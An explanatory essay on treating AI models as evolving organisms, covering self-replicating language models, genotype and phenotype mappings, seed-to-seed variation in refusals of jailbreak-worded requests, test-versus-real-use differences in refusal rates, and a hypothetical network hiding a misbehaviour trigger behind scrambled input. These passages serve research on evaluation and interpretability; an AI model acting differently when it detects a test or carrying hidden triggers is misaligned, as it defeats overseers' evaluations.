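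In neuroevolution, an outside program usually does the copying. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attempts to make networks copy themselves. In 2018, Chang and Lipson built a network that could predict its own weights, but its copies were imperfect, and after some generations its descendants could no longer do their other task. In 2024, Shvartzman and Ram trained networks both to classify data and to copy the bit string that specified their own architecture and settings. Copying errors acted as mutations.

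### A program as the genome

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built some replicators with a text as the genome and others with the weights as the genome. Hintze wanted to know whether a language model can evolve by natural selection, which would make it alive by one definition. Most of the models were kept small, at about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, so that building new ones in every generation was practical.

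In the first set-up, the genome is the text of a computer program. An environment that Hintze calls "the box" takes it through a cycle:

1. The box runs the genome, which writes a training script.
2. The script creates a network with random weights and trains it to respond to a fixed opening phrase with the full text of the genome.
3. The box gives the trained model this phrase and draws its reply one character at a time. The reply is the offspring's genome, and the cycle starts again.

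The cycle uses the genome both as instructions and as a text to copy, as in von Neumann's automaton. Training is development, and every generation has to repeat it because the box prevents an offspring from copying its parent's weights. The model samples each character from a probability distribution, so it occasionally picks a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations.

The first ancestor, which the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, was 1,791 bytes long, at one byte per character. Hintze followed it for three generations and drew 20 offspring in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. If every character has the same chance e of being wrong, a genome of n characters comes out perfect with probability

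(1 − e)^n.

By this formula, 43 exact copies out of 60 correspond to an error rate of about one character in 5,400. None of the imperfect copies could reproduce, because nearly any change to a short program breaks it. One saved its trained model under a misspelled file name, so the box could not find it.

To check whether offspring could inherit an error, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program. One offspring had "evs." in a comment where its parent had "ever". All 20 of its offspring had the same mistake, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. The text is therefore inherited as a genotype should be, at least when the changes aren't lethal.

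Hintze then tested whether selection could improve an ancestor that copied itself poorly. In this ancestor, 48 lines of simple arithmetic computed settings such as the network's width and the learning rate. The program skipped any line that a mutation had garbled, so a mutation there changed a setting slightly instead of breaking the program. The ancestor learned so slowly that only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies.

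A population of 100 descendants then competed under a fixed budget. Each organism had B units of computation, spent C on its own training and paid R for each offspring, which left it with

k = (B − C)/R

offspring, rounded down. The ancestor's training cost 15.6 of its 40 units, so at 1 unit each it had 24 offspring. The box drew the next generation at random from everyone's offspring. An organism could therefore leave more descendants by training more cheaply or by copying itself more accurately.

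Over 16 generations, exact copying rose from 5.5 to 92 percent. By the same formula, errors fell from about one character in 950 to one in 33,000. The population nearly went extinct in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of its 100 members were viable. Two mutations account for the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two lines of arithmetic. The first made the network slightly wider, and the second raised the learning rate. All 88 viable organisms in the last generation had inherited both.

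This result comes from a single population, so it shows that such improvement can happen but not how often. The improvement also depended on how Hintze measured success. In an earlier run, organisms became parents in proportion to how little they trained, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its network took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

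### A perfect score at step 107

So far, selection had acted only on copying. Hintze next gave a genome a task unrelated to copying. An agent with four sensors and a blind spot has to catch falling blocks 2 cells wide and avoid blocks 4 cells wide. It can't always tell them apart from one set of sensor readings, so it also has two bits of memory. A table of 64 letters in the genome controls the agent, with one letter for each combination of sensor readings and memory. The letter sets the agent's next move and what it remembers.

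An accurate copier would hardly ever change this table. Hintze's training script therefore trained each model on eight versions of its genome, with about one in sixteen of the table's letters replaced at random. The model learned to reproduce the program reliably but not the table, and its offspring differed from it in about four of the table's 64 letters.

Hintze followed a single lineage. At each step, the box generated 20 offspring, scored their tables on 80 trials and kept the highest scorer that could develop and produce a viable offspring of its own. The ancestor got 47.5 percent of the trials right. The lineage reached 80 percent at step 8, which is more than any table without memory can score. It reached a perfect score at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor.

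The lineage adapted about as fast as simulated lineages in which an ordinary program mutated the table. This isn't surprising, because the box read the table straight from the genome's text and used the trained network only to copy the table with a few changes, not to catch blocks. The genome as a whole was therefore an indirect encoding of a network, but the part that evolved to catch blocks was a direct encoding of the agent's behaviour.

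The parts of the genome that were not under selection deteriorated. At step 2, a mutation in the training code doubled the resources needed to make a copy, but this didn't affect selection, which depended only on the score. By step 97, the code that varied the table could no longer write three of the twelve possible letters.

Another lineage shows how much a text genome can differ from the model's behavior. Hintze added 100 facts to a genome as questions with answers, such as the capital of France. A model trained only to reproduce the genome copied all 100 lines correctly but couldn't answer any of the questions when they were asked separately. It could answer them only after the script also trained it on each question by itself. Selection in this lineage favored efficient, accurate copying and ignored the answers. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated and the model answered 84 questions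 correctly. No beneficial mutation arose, so a text genome doesn't guarantee adaptation.

### The weights as the genome

In the second set-up, Hintze reversed the roles. An organism is now a set of 10,761 weights. The box draws a text from the model as before, but this text is a program that loads the parent's weights, changes some of them at random and saves the result as the child. The child receives the weights but not the text. A mistake in the parent's text may harm the parent or disrupt the building of its child, but the child doesn't inherit the mistake because it writes its own text from its own weights.

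The text also contains the table for the block-catching task, with each letter written eight times and read by majority. An organism whose program works has a fitness of

1.2^c,

where c is the number of trials, out of 80, that its table gets right. One more correct trial therefore raises fitness by 20 percent. The ancestor got 40 right. Each generation had 100 organisms, and the box drew 100 parents in proportion to fitness, with repeats allowed, and gave each draw one child.

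Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so about one weight changed per child. At the lowest rate, about one child in 30 had any change. At every rate, the average score of viable organisms rose from the ancestor's 50 percent to between 57 and 60 percent and then stopped improving, and no population came close to a perfect score.

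The share of viable organisms also fell, faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out. Hintze attributes this to how much of the text is program code. Code takes up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes, so a mutation that changes the text usually changes the code, and most such changes are harmful. Harmful changes accumulated faster than selection removed them.

Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate escaped extinction because they stopped mutating. In each, the weights had changed so that the model wrote a comment mark in the middle of the line of code that alters the child's weights. The computer ignored the rest of that line, so every child was an exact copy. Exact copying gives an organism an immediate advantage because none of its children carries a lethal mutation, but its descendants can no longer adapt. Hintze tried to prevent this by giving no fitness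 to children identical to their parents, but all 80 populations in that trial died out.

### Did the choice of genotype cause the difference?

The lineage with a text genome reached a perfect score and 400 populations with a weights genome did not, but the two set-ups differed in several other ways:

| | Text genome | Weights genome |
|---|---|---|
| Passed to offspring | A text of 3,495 bytes | 10,761 weights |
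| Made anew each generation | The weights, by training | The text, by drawing from the model |
| Where mutations fell | Mostly in the 64 letters of the table | In any weight |
| Choice of parents | The best viable one of 20 offspring | 100 random draws, weighted by fitness |
| Check on offspring before selection | Must itself have a viable offspring | Its own program must work |
| Offspring produced | About 2,100 in 107 steps | Up to 500,000 per population |
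| Result | Perfect score | 57 to 60 percent on average |

The weights populations had far more offspring to select from, so a shortage of trials doesn't explain their failure. The most important difference is probably which parts could mutate. Hintze also thinks the text lineage succeeded because only its table varied, while mutations in the weights populations hit both the table and the copying program. A fair test would use the same selection scheme for both set-ups and protect the copying program from mutation in both or in neither.

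But part of this difference may come from using weights. An engineer can easily mark 64 letters in a text and vary only those, but a network has no matching group of 64 weights, because the same weights help to write both the table and the program. Even so, an engineer could keep the copying program outside the network, and two other studies suggest that this helps.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied random changes and selection to language models with up to 8 billion weights. In each round, an outside program makes 30 versions of the model, adds different random noise ε_n to all the weights θ of each, and scores them on a task. It then updates the original:

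θ ← θ + α · (1/30) Σ Z_n ε_n,

where Z_n is version n's score relative to the average and α sets the size of the step. The new model moves towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. On a puzzle that asks for a target number from a few given numbers, a model with 3 billion weights improved from 10.0 to 60.5 percent correct. The best result from reinforcement learning on the same model was 32.5 percent.

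These models had already had ordinary pre-training, and the new weights combine 30 versions instead of descending from one parent. Still, the experiment shows that changing weights at random and selecting on the results can work in models vastly larger than Hintze's. The noise could make a model worse at the puzzle or damage its other abilities, but it couldn't damage the program that copied the model. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) notes that Qiu and colleagues hadn't thoroughly analysed how models degrade as this training continues, and reports that models trained this way forget earlier abilities. Hintze's lineages similarly lost traits that weren't selected for.

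Pedersen and colleagues came closer to Hintze's second set-up, with networks that generate the mutations for their own offspring. The computer first copies the parent exactly, and the parent then generates random changes that are added to the copy. Each network can raise or lower its own mutation rate, but a little noise always remains, so no lineage can stop mutating. In one test, the networks had to balance a pole on a cart, and after 600 generations the researchers swapped the left and right controls. The population recovered nearly all of its performance within a few generations. Weights can therefore serve as a genotype for networks that adapt, and the stall in Hintze's populations seems to result mainly from exposing the copying program to mutation.

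### Teaching a child

Hintze's first two set-ups used models that held almost no information beyond their own genome. The third used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 600 million weights that Alibaba pre-trained on about 36 trillion word fragments. A model could not write out a genome large enough to hold all that text, so the child had to learn from its parent.

Hintze first fine-tuned the parent to write a genome when given the opening phrase. When the box runs this genome, it has the parent write a large amount of text without any topic or question to guide it. A new network with the same architecture and random weights then trains on this text. It learns to match the probabilities that the parent gave to every possible next fragment, not just the fragments that the parent happened to write. The measure of mismatch is

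KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)],

where p(v) is the parent's probability for fragment v and q(v) is the child's. It is zero only when the two agree completely. At regular intervals, the child also trains on the genome itself.

The child learned the genome much sooner than it learned its parent's knowledge. After the child had trained on about 1 billion fragments of its parent's text, most of the genomes it wrote worked, and many were exact copies. A genome written by a child that had trained on 800 million fragments was used to train a grandchild.

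To measure knowledge, Hintze used seven standard tests and calculated

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance).

If a parent gets 55 percent on a four-choice test and its child gets 35, for example, the child has recovered a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. After training on 2 billion fragments, the child recovered about a third on average across the seven tests. The curve that fitted the results best levelled off at 41 percent, but a straight line fitted about as well, so it is unclear how much further training would help. The child was more likely to keep the facts its parent was surest of. Training it took two days on a rented data-centre processor, or three on a consumer graphics card, so Hintze considers evolving a population of good copies infeasible for now.

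The method partly explains why the child inherited the genome better than the knowledge. The child trained repeatedly on the exact text of the genome, whereas a particular fact might appear in the parent's writing once or not at all. The genome is also short, and Hintze could check it line by line. The result therefore shows that a model can pass on its genome almost perfectly without passing on most of its advantage on these tests, but not that programs are in general easier to inherit than knowledge.

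### A role that different parts can fill

Hintze's first two set-ups both contain a small network and a program text, but they pass on different errors. Suppose a model writes one wrong letter in a comment. In the first set-up, its descendants inherit the letter because the text is what passes to them. In the second, the letter disappears because the next generation writes its text afresh. If a trained network's weights change at random, the second set-up passes the change on directly, while the first discards the weights and passes on the change only if it happens to alter the text.

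So a text or a set of weights is a genotype if reproduction copies it, along with its errors, and uses it to produce the next individual, regardless of what it is made of or how much it influences behaviour. Fine-tuning does this with the weights, and training from scratch does it with the recipe. One process can also copy more than one thing. Hintze proposed, but did not test, a replicator that copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on a collection of texts, which it also passes on with small changes. Its offspring would inherit changes to both the weights and the texts, so both would be part of its genotype.

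## What is the phenotype, and how much does a fixed genotype leave open?

The trained network was part of the phenotype in Hintze's first set-up and the genotype in the second. Anyone asking how much an ordinary model's genotype leaves open also has to decide whether the trained network is the genotype or part of the phenotype, and which feature of the model to predict.

### Four candidates

An AI model's phenotype could be any of these:

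1. The trained network, meaning the architecture with its final weights.
2. The input-output function, which gives the probability of every possible reply to every possible context.
3. A stable disposition, such as how often the model refuses requests for medical advice.
4. What the model does in one context, such as its reply to a particular message.

The network determines the function, though different networks can compute the same one. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, the weights file changes but the function doesn't. Two models with different functions can also share a disposition. For example, both may refuse 40 percent of a set of requests without refusing the same ones. A model that refuses a certain request 40 percent of the time may or may not refuse it on a given try, because the model draws its words at random.

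On the recipe mapping, all four can belong to the phenotype, since training produces them. An animal's phenotype similarly includes its brain, its temperament and its behavior at a given moment. On the weights mapping, the network is the genotype and the input-output function is its reaction norm.

| Candidate | Recipe mapping | Weights mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Phenotype | Genotype |
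| Input-output function | Phenotype | Reaction norm |
| Stable disposition | Phenotype | Summary of the reaction norm over some range of contexts |
| Behaviour in one context | Phenotype at one moment | Phenotype |

If the training recipe is the genotype, the reaction norm maps training data to trained models, rather than contexts to replies. How much the recipe determines also depends on which candidate phenotype we choose. Training with a new seed always changes the exact weights but may hardly change a test score.

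### How geneticists divide up variation

Nobody can say how many centimetres of a person's height came from genes and how many from food. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin compares this with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

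Geneticists therefore divide up the differences between individuals instead. They write an individual's distance from the population average as

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e,

where Y is the individual's trait value and m is the population average. G is the average for everyone with the same genotype, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part of the result for a particular genotype in a particular environment that the two averages don't account for. The remainder, e, includes measurement error and developmental noise, which *Isolating and quantifying the role of developmental noise in generating phenotypic variation* defines as the difference in outcomes when genotype and environment are fixed.

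The variance of a trait is the average squared distance from m. In terms of variance, the equation becomes

V_P = V_G + V_E + V_G×E + 2Cov(G, E) + V_e,

where V_P is the phenotypic variance and Cov(G, E) is the covariance, which measures whether certain genotypes tend to occur in certain environments. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives the example of plants whose genes make them large and whose roots also find richer soil. The entry writes the covariance without the 2, but simple arithmetic shows why the 2 belongs there. Suppose half the plants in a field have genes that add 10 centimetres to their height, and the other half have genes that subtract 10. Half the plots also add 10 centimetres, and the other half subtract 10. If the plants land in plots at random, the variance is 100 + 100 = 200. If every tall-growing plant lands in a rich plot, each plant is 20 centimetres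 above or below the average and the variance is 400. The covariance is 100, and it has added 200.

In an AI system, the terms would be roughly as follows, counting the training data as environment.

| Term | Recipe mapping | Weights mapping |
|---|---|---|
| V_G | Differences between recipes | Differences between models |
| V_E | Differences between data sets | Differences between contexts |
| V_G×E | A change to the code that helps with one data set and hurts with another | A context that makes one model more cautious and another less |
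| 2Cov(G, E) | Companies with better training code also have better data | Programmers send their coding tasks to the models that are best at coding |
| V_e | The random seed, and rounding during training | The random choice of words, and rounding when the model runs |

The covariance is the hardest term to interpret. Lynch and Bourrat argue in *Interpreting Heritability Causally* that experts disagree about such cases because they use "genotype", "phenotype" and "environment" inconsistently. In the coding example, a model that succeeds at most of the tasks people send it does so partly because of its weights and partly because people know what it is good at. Whether to credit all of that success to the model depends on whether its reputation counts as part of its environment or as an effect of its weights.

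### An invented example: which model is more cautious?

Two hypothetical models, A and B, receive questions about medicines. Some users ask plainly, while others put the same question in a short story. The refusal rates below are invented.

| | Plain question | Question in a story | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Model B | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Average | 50% | 30% | 40% |

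Each model's row is its reaction norm. On a graph the two lines would cross, because A refuses more plain questions and B refuses more stories. If each model gets equal numbers of both, the four rates are 30, 30, 10 and 10 points from the overall average of 40, so

V_P = (30² + 30² + 10² + 10²)/4 = 500.

Both models average 40 percent, so V_G is 0. The contexts average 50 and 30 percent, so V_E is 100. The covariance is 0 because both models get the same mix of contexts. The remaining 400 is interaction. By this calculation, differences between the models explain none of the variance, although the two models differ by 40 points in each context.

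Now suppose that 90 percent of the questions are plain. A refuses 64 percent of its questions and B refuses 32 percent, so A looks twice as cautious. V_G rises from 0 to 256, which is 59 percent of the total variance of 436. If 90 percent of the questions are stories instead, A refuses 16 percent and B refuses 48 percent. Neither model has changed, and neither is more cautious on both kinds of question.

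Lewontin's main objection to dividing up variance is that the result describes only the genotypes and environments in the sample, and can change completely when the mix changes. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. In the example with equal numbers of plain questions and stories, a company that withdrew B and kept only A would raise the variance from 500 to 900, because A is more sensitive to how people ask.

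The environment can change a trait even when its broad-sense heritability, the proportion of variance due to genotype (V_G/V_P), is high. People often assume it can't, which Lewontin calls a fallacy. If everyone asked plain questions, all the variation in refusal rates would be between models and the heritability would be 1, but A's refusal rate would still fall from 70 to 10 percent once people started writing stories.

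The result also depends on whether the phenotype is a refusal rate or a single reply. If we score each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0, the rates in the table have a variance of 0.05. For a case with refusal rate p, the random draw adds a variance of p(1 − p), which averages 0.19 over the four cases. The random draw then accounts for 0.19 out of 0.24, or 79 percent, of the variance in single replies, but for none of the variance in the rates.

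### Training the same recipe again

If the training recipe is the genotype, researchers can measure the noise directly by keeping the architecture, code, settings and data the same and training again with a different random seed. The seed usually sets both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the text.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 such runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy hardly varied between seeds of the same size, and most runs went through the same phases of learning at about the same steps. But in two of the ten runs at the largest size, the training error suddenly jumped, and the finished models did clearly worse than the other eight. Statistics of their weights had begun to look unusual long before their test scores fell. However, the researchers needed about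 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, so they couldn't have spotted a bad run early this way.

Individual answers varied much more than average accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often two models choose the same answer and p_e is how often they would do so by chance. By the end of training κ was about 0.5. On questions with four options, if chance agreement is 25 percent, this means that two models gave the same answer about 63 percent of the time. Models this small have to guess at many questions, so some of the disagreement is probably between guesses. Even so, someone could have predicted the score of a new run quite well without being able to predict which questions it would get right.

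*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that models from five of the seeds at each size gave to every possible next word fragment. From about step 256 to step 2,000, the models got better at predicting the text while becoming less alike. After that, the larger models slowly grew more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had been before training. The models agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and they ended further apart on rare words than they had started.

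Seeds can also matter more on unfamiliar material. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six copies of a speech recognition model that researchers fine-tuned with different seeds. On a held-out set of recordings similar to the training data, the copies' error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On a second, different set, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and a copy's error rate on the first set didn't predict its error rate on the second.

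Biologists call a similar pattern canalisation. Lewontin describes traits that vary little, whatever the genotype, across the environments most common in a species' history, but vary much more in new environments. A likely reason for the pattern in AI is that training corrects a model only on its training data. Two runs can therefore produce models that handle other inputs differently.

The effect of a change in training often has the same direction from seed to seed but varies in size. In every case that *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports, fine-tuning made models more harmful, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra stage of training with three seeds on models with 3 billion weights. The effect had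 the same direction with all three seeds for every category of practical task, but on a grammar test it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

Such differences are large enough to mislead people who compare recipes by training each one once. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports this problem in its own comparisons. When the fine-tuning was repeated with only the seed changed, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

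### Do separate runs refuse the same requests?

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in the newest of these experiments, reported in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of 1 billion weights that other researchers had pre-trained on 25 data sets, using three seeds for each. They gave two copies of each model the same safety fine-tuning with different seeds, which made 150 models. They collected 20 replies from each model to each of about 3,200 requests for harmful material, worded to get around a model's training, and calculated how often each model refused each request.

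They correlated these rates across the requests for each pair of models, correcting for the noise of having only 20 replies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' refusal rates varied from request to request in exactly the same pattern.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-trained weights | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pre-training runs | 0.811 |
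| Neither the data nor the pre-training run | 0.779 |

If the influences simply add up, these figures imply that about 78 percent of the variation across requests is common to all the models, because some requests are harder to refuse than others. Another 3 percent comes from the data set, 17 percent from the particular pre-training run and 2 percent from the fine-tuning seed. Which requests a model refused therefore depended far more on chance differences between training runs than on which of the 25 data sets it used.

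The result was different for a model's overall refusal rate. The data set accounted for 49 percent of the variance in that rate, the pre-training run for 32 percent and the fine-tuning seed for 19 percent. These estimates are rough, and the data set's share could be anywhere from 12 to 70 percent. Still, the choice of phenotype matters, because the data appear to have a large influence on how often a model refuses and very little on which requests it refuses.

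Even the general tendency was hard to judge from one model. When Chang and colleagues ranked two data sets using one model from each, the result reversed the ranking based on six-model averages 23 percent of the time.

Chang and colleagues call two models that share pre-trained weights "MZ twins" (monozygotic, or identical, twins). The name fits if the weights are the genotype, but if the training recipe is the genotype, the identical twins are models from separate runs on the same data, which were much less alike.

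Reusing the seed made little difference. Chang and colleagues pre-trained one of the models twice more, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. After fine-tuning, the models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared pre-trained weights. The remaining source of variation was how the chips carried out the arithmetic, so tiny rounding differences early in training must have grown until the runs differed almost as much as runs with different seeds.

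These are small models from one family, and the automatic judge that labelled the replies missed many refusals. Human labels for four of the models showed the same pattern, though the difference between pairs that shared weights and pairs that didn't was somewhat smaller. Nobody has a comparable set of repeated runs for the largest commercial models, because each run would cost so much. The larger models in Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison became more alike late in training, so the small-model results may not fully apply to larger ones.

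### Genetically identical fish

The Amazon molly is a small, all-female fish whose daughters are clones of their mother. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf used it to test whether animals with the same genes and upbringing would behave alike (*Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, 2017). Directly after birth, they put the mollies into separate compartments of standardised tanks, with the same food and temperature. At seven weeks, they filmed each fish four times in an open tank and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

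Four measurements per fish made it possible to tell lasting differences between fish from changes in one fish from day to day. Biologists call the share due to lasting differences repeatability:

R = V_between/(V_between + V_within).

Bierbach and colleagues found that R was about 0.3, whereas it would be close to 0 without any lasting differences. Keeping other fish from the same broods in groups for their first 7 or 28 days made no detectable difference to how much individuals varied. Overall, the clones varied about as much as a related species whose members differ genetically. The researchers later reported in *Author Correction* (2026) that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish, and that the main findings were the same with the right sizes.

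Such differences can also affect reproduction. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, followed clonal fish for 280 days and counted 2,522 offspring in 152 broods. Individual fish differed consistently in offspring size and brood size. *What makes each of us unique?* describes an experiment on mammals in which Klaus Gärtner split very early embryos in two and placed the halves in different surrogate mothers. Genes and shared environment left 70 to 80 percent of the variation in the animals' body weight unexplained.

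The percentages for fish and AI models aren't comparable, because the 30 percent for fish is a share of the variation among clones and the 17 percent for a pre-training run is a share of the variation across thousands of requests. But in both cases researchers held the genotype and surroundings as constant as they could, and lasting individual differences still appeared.

The causes are much easier to separate in AI. Bierbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether their fish differed because of slight differences in the smell of the water, chemical marks on the DNA or chance events inside the growing fish. Human twin studies have the same problem. *Nonshared environment* explains that they count internal biological noise as "nonshared environment" simply because it isn't genetic. Chang and colleagues could repeat a run with the same starting weights, the same order of data or both, and see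 what each contributed. Sharing only the starting weights or only the order of data didn't make two runs detectably more alike.

The amount of noise can depend on the genotype. According to *Genomic Analysis of QTLs and Genes Altering Natural Variation in Stochastic Noise*, some genetic lines of the plant *Arabidopsis* vary more than others when grown in a single environment, and this tendency is highly heritable. Architecture may have a similar effect in AI, since larger and smaller models differed in how far models trained from different seeds converged. A developer could therefore choose a recipe partly for how consistently it produces the same kind of model.

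### One set of weights in many contexts

If the weights are the genotype, the seed has already had its effect, and the question is how much one finished model's behaviour varies with its context. In the refusal experiment, the 78 percent of variation that all the models shared came from the requests themselves. Nearly every model refused the plainest harmful requests and complied with the most effective attempts to get around its training, so the wording of a request mattered more than which of the 150 models received it. As Lewontin would point out, that share is specific to the sample. The models were the same size and had the same safety training, while the researchers had collected the requests from several sources that differed widely in difficulty.

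The 17 percent that belonged to particular pre-training runs is mostly interaction in the weights mapping. So one model may usually refuse a request that another usually answers, even if the two have similar refusal rates overall. This is the crossing pattern from the invented example, across thousands of contexts instead of two.

Instructions can change the context as much as the wording of a request can. A developer may tell a model to answer as a pirate, a strict teacher or a character in a game, and the same weights will produce quite different replies. Each persona is the value of the same reaction norm in a different context, not a separate phenotype within the model.

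Signs that a conversation is a test are also part of the context, so a stable disposition is hard to measure. Suppose that "plain question" in the invented table meant "looks like a test", and "question in a story" meant "looks like real use". A developer who ran only tests would find refusal rates of 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B, and would choose A as the more cautious model. But in real use, A would refuse 10 percent of the questions and B would refuse 50 percent. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of how often each model refuses in tests. The developer would have to vary how realistic the tests look, as a botanist plants cuttings from the same plant at several elevations.

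Some of the variation that users notice also comes from context they can't see. Two people who type the same question may get different answers because one company has added its own instructions, or because the model has access to notes from earlier conversations. This looks random to the user, but someone who can read the whole context can see that it's an effect of the environment.

### Identical requests and different answers

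A model can give different replies to the same context, mainly because it draws each fragment of text at random. Chang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Larsen in which new random draws and changes in temperature, which controls how random the draws are, reversed a model's decision to refuse on about a quarter of prompts. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable fragment, so it should give the same reply every time.

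In practice, a model at temperature 0 often doesn't give the same reply to the same request. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0, which produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City".

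The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, a computer using ordinary floating-point numbers gets

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

but

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to affect a number as large as 10²⁰, so it disappears in the rounding.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the difference comes from other people's requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, so the same request goes through slightly different arithmetic when the server is busy. The effect on each probability is tiny, but if two fragments are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and all the later text then follows from that different choice. Many engineers had blamed parallel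 computing, on the theory that the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results in that order. However, the operations a language model normally uses when it runs give identical results if the computer repeats them on identical inputs.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order for any batch size. With the new version, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work to offer repeatable output.

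### Missing information or chance?

These results can be put into one formula. If θ stands for the weights and c for the whole context, the reply is

y = F(θ, c, u, a),

where u stands for the random draws and a for the software, the hardware and the order in which they do the arithmetic. With all four fixed, F gives one reply. The random draws normally come from a program that generates numbers from a seed, so an engineer can record them and use them again. Barring a hardware fault, the same model will then give the same reply to the same context however many times anyone runs it.

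No organism can be repeated in this way. Bierbach and colleagues could raise a clone of a fish, but they couldn't return the same fish to its birth and have the same molecules collide in the same order. Some of what biologists call noise may have causes they could eventually measure, such as a slightly warmer corner of a tank. But they can't rerun a life with all those causes fixed, so they can't find out how much variation would remain.

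For AI, the equivalent uncertainty depends on who is making the prediction. A user of an online chatbot doesn't know the hidden instructions, the random draws or how busy the server is, so they can at best predict how likely various replies are. An engineer with the weights and a complete record of the other inputs can find the exact reply by running the model. If the engineer instead predicts the reply without running the model and gets it wrong, chance can't explain the error, because the model could have given only one reply.

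## Can a model's behaviour be read from its weights?

Running a model shows what it does in one context, but nobody can run it in every context. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten fragments. Reading a model's behaviour from its weights would mean studying the weights, instead of collecting replies, to learn something general about the model, such as whether it flatters users or which phrase makes it misbehave.

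### Determined but not readable

Atkinson (2024) writes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and architecture together specify its behaviour on all possible inputs. Atkinson then asks why researchers don't simply train a program to turn weights into explanations, but admits that this idea may be naive.

The answer is that weights can determine a behaviour without anyone being able to tell from them what it will be. In a very small network, reading is easy. Take

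f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3).

We can tell from the numbers that the output is 0 until x reaches 1, rises steadily to 2 at x = 3 and then stays at 2. A language model does much the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights, and its function is just as definite, but nobody can sketch its graph.

More computing power would not always make it possible to read a model's behaviour from its weights. A programmer could build a network that scrambles its input, compares the result with a stored value and misbehaves only if the two match. The weights would determine which input triggers the misbehaviour, but with a good scrambling method, nobody could find that input by studying them.

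### Many weight files for one function

Different weights can also produce exactly the same behaviour, as when an engineer swaps two neurons. A layer of n different hidden units, the neurons between input and output, has

n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 2 × 1

possible orders, and all of them give the same function. For a layer of 32 units, that is about 2.6 × 10³⁵ files. There are infinitely many more, because an engineer can double the numbers going into a unit such as max(0, x − 1) and halve the number coming out: 2 · max(0, x − 1) equals 1 · max(0, 2x − 2).

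The genetic code is many-to-one too. Cells read DNA in triplets, and 61 of the 64 triplets each specify one of 20 amino acids. Leucine, serine and arginine have six triplets each, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 DNA sequences produce the same chain of those three. The equivalence is less exact than in a network, since the choice of triplet can affect how fast a cell makes the protein. A trait can also have several genetic causes. Many adults in Europe and in East Africa can digest milk, but the mutations responsible usually differ between the two regions.

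Different sets of weights can give the same function. This doesn't make it harder in principle to predict behaviour from weights, because each set gives only one function, but it does prevent anyone from working back from behaviour to a single set. It also makes models hard to compare. Two models from separate training runs may have similar units in different places, so the 5,000th weight in one has no particular counterpart in the other. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order, which makes their differences easier to study. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that people typically view weights as the end product of training. Anyone who treats them as data to read has to deal with these duplicates.

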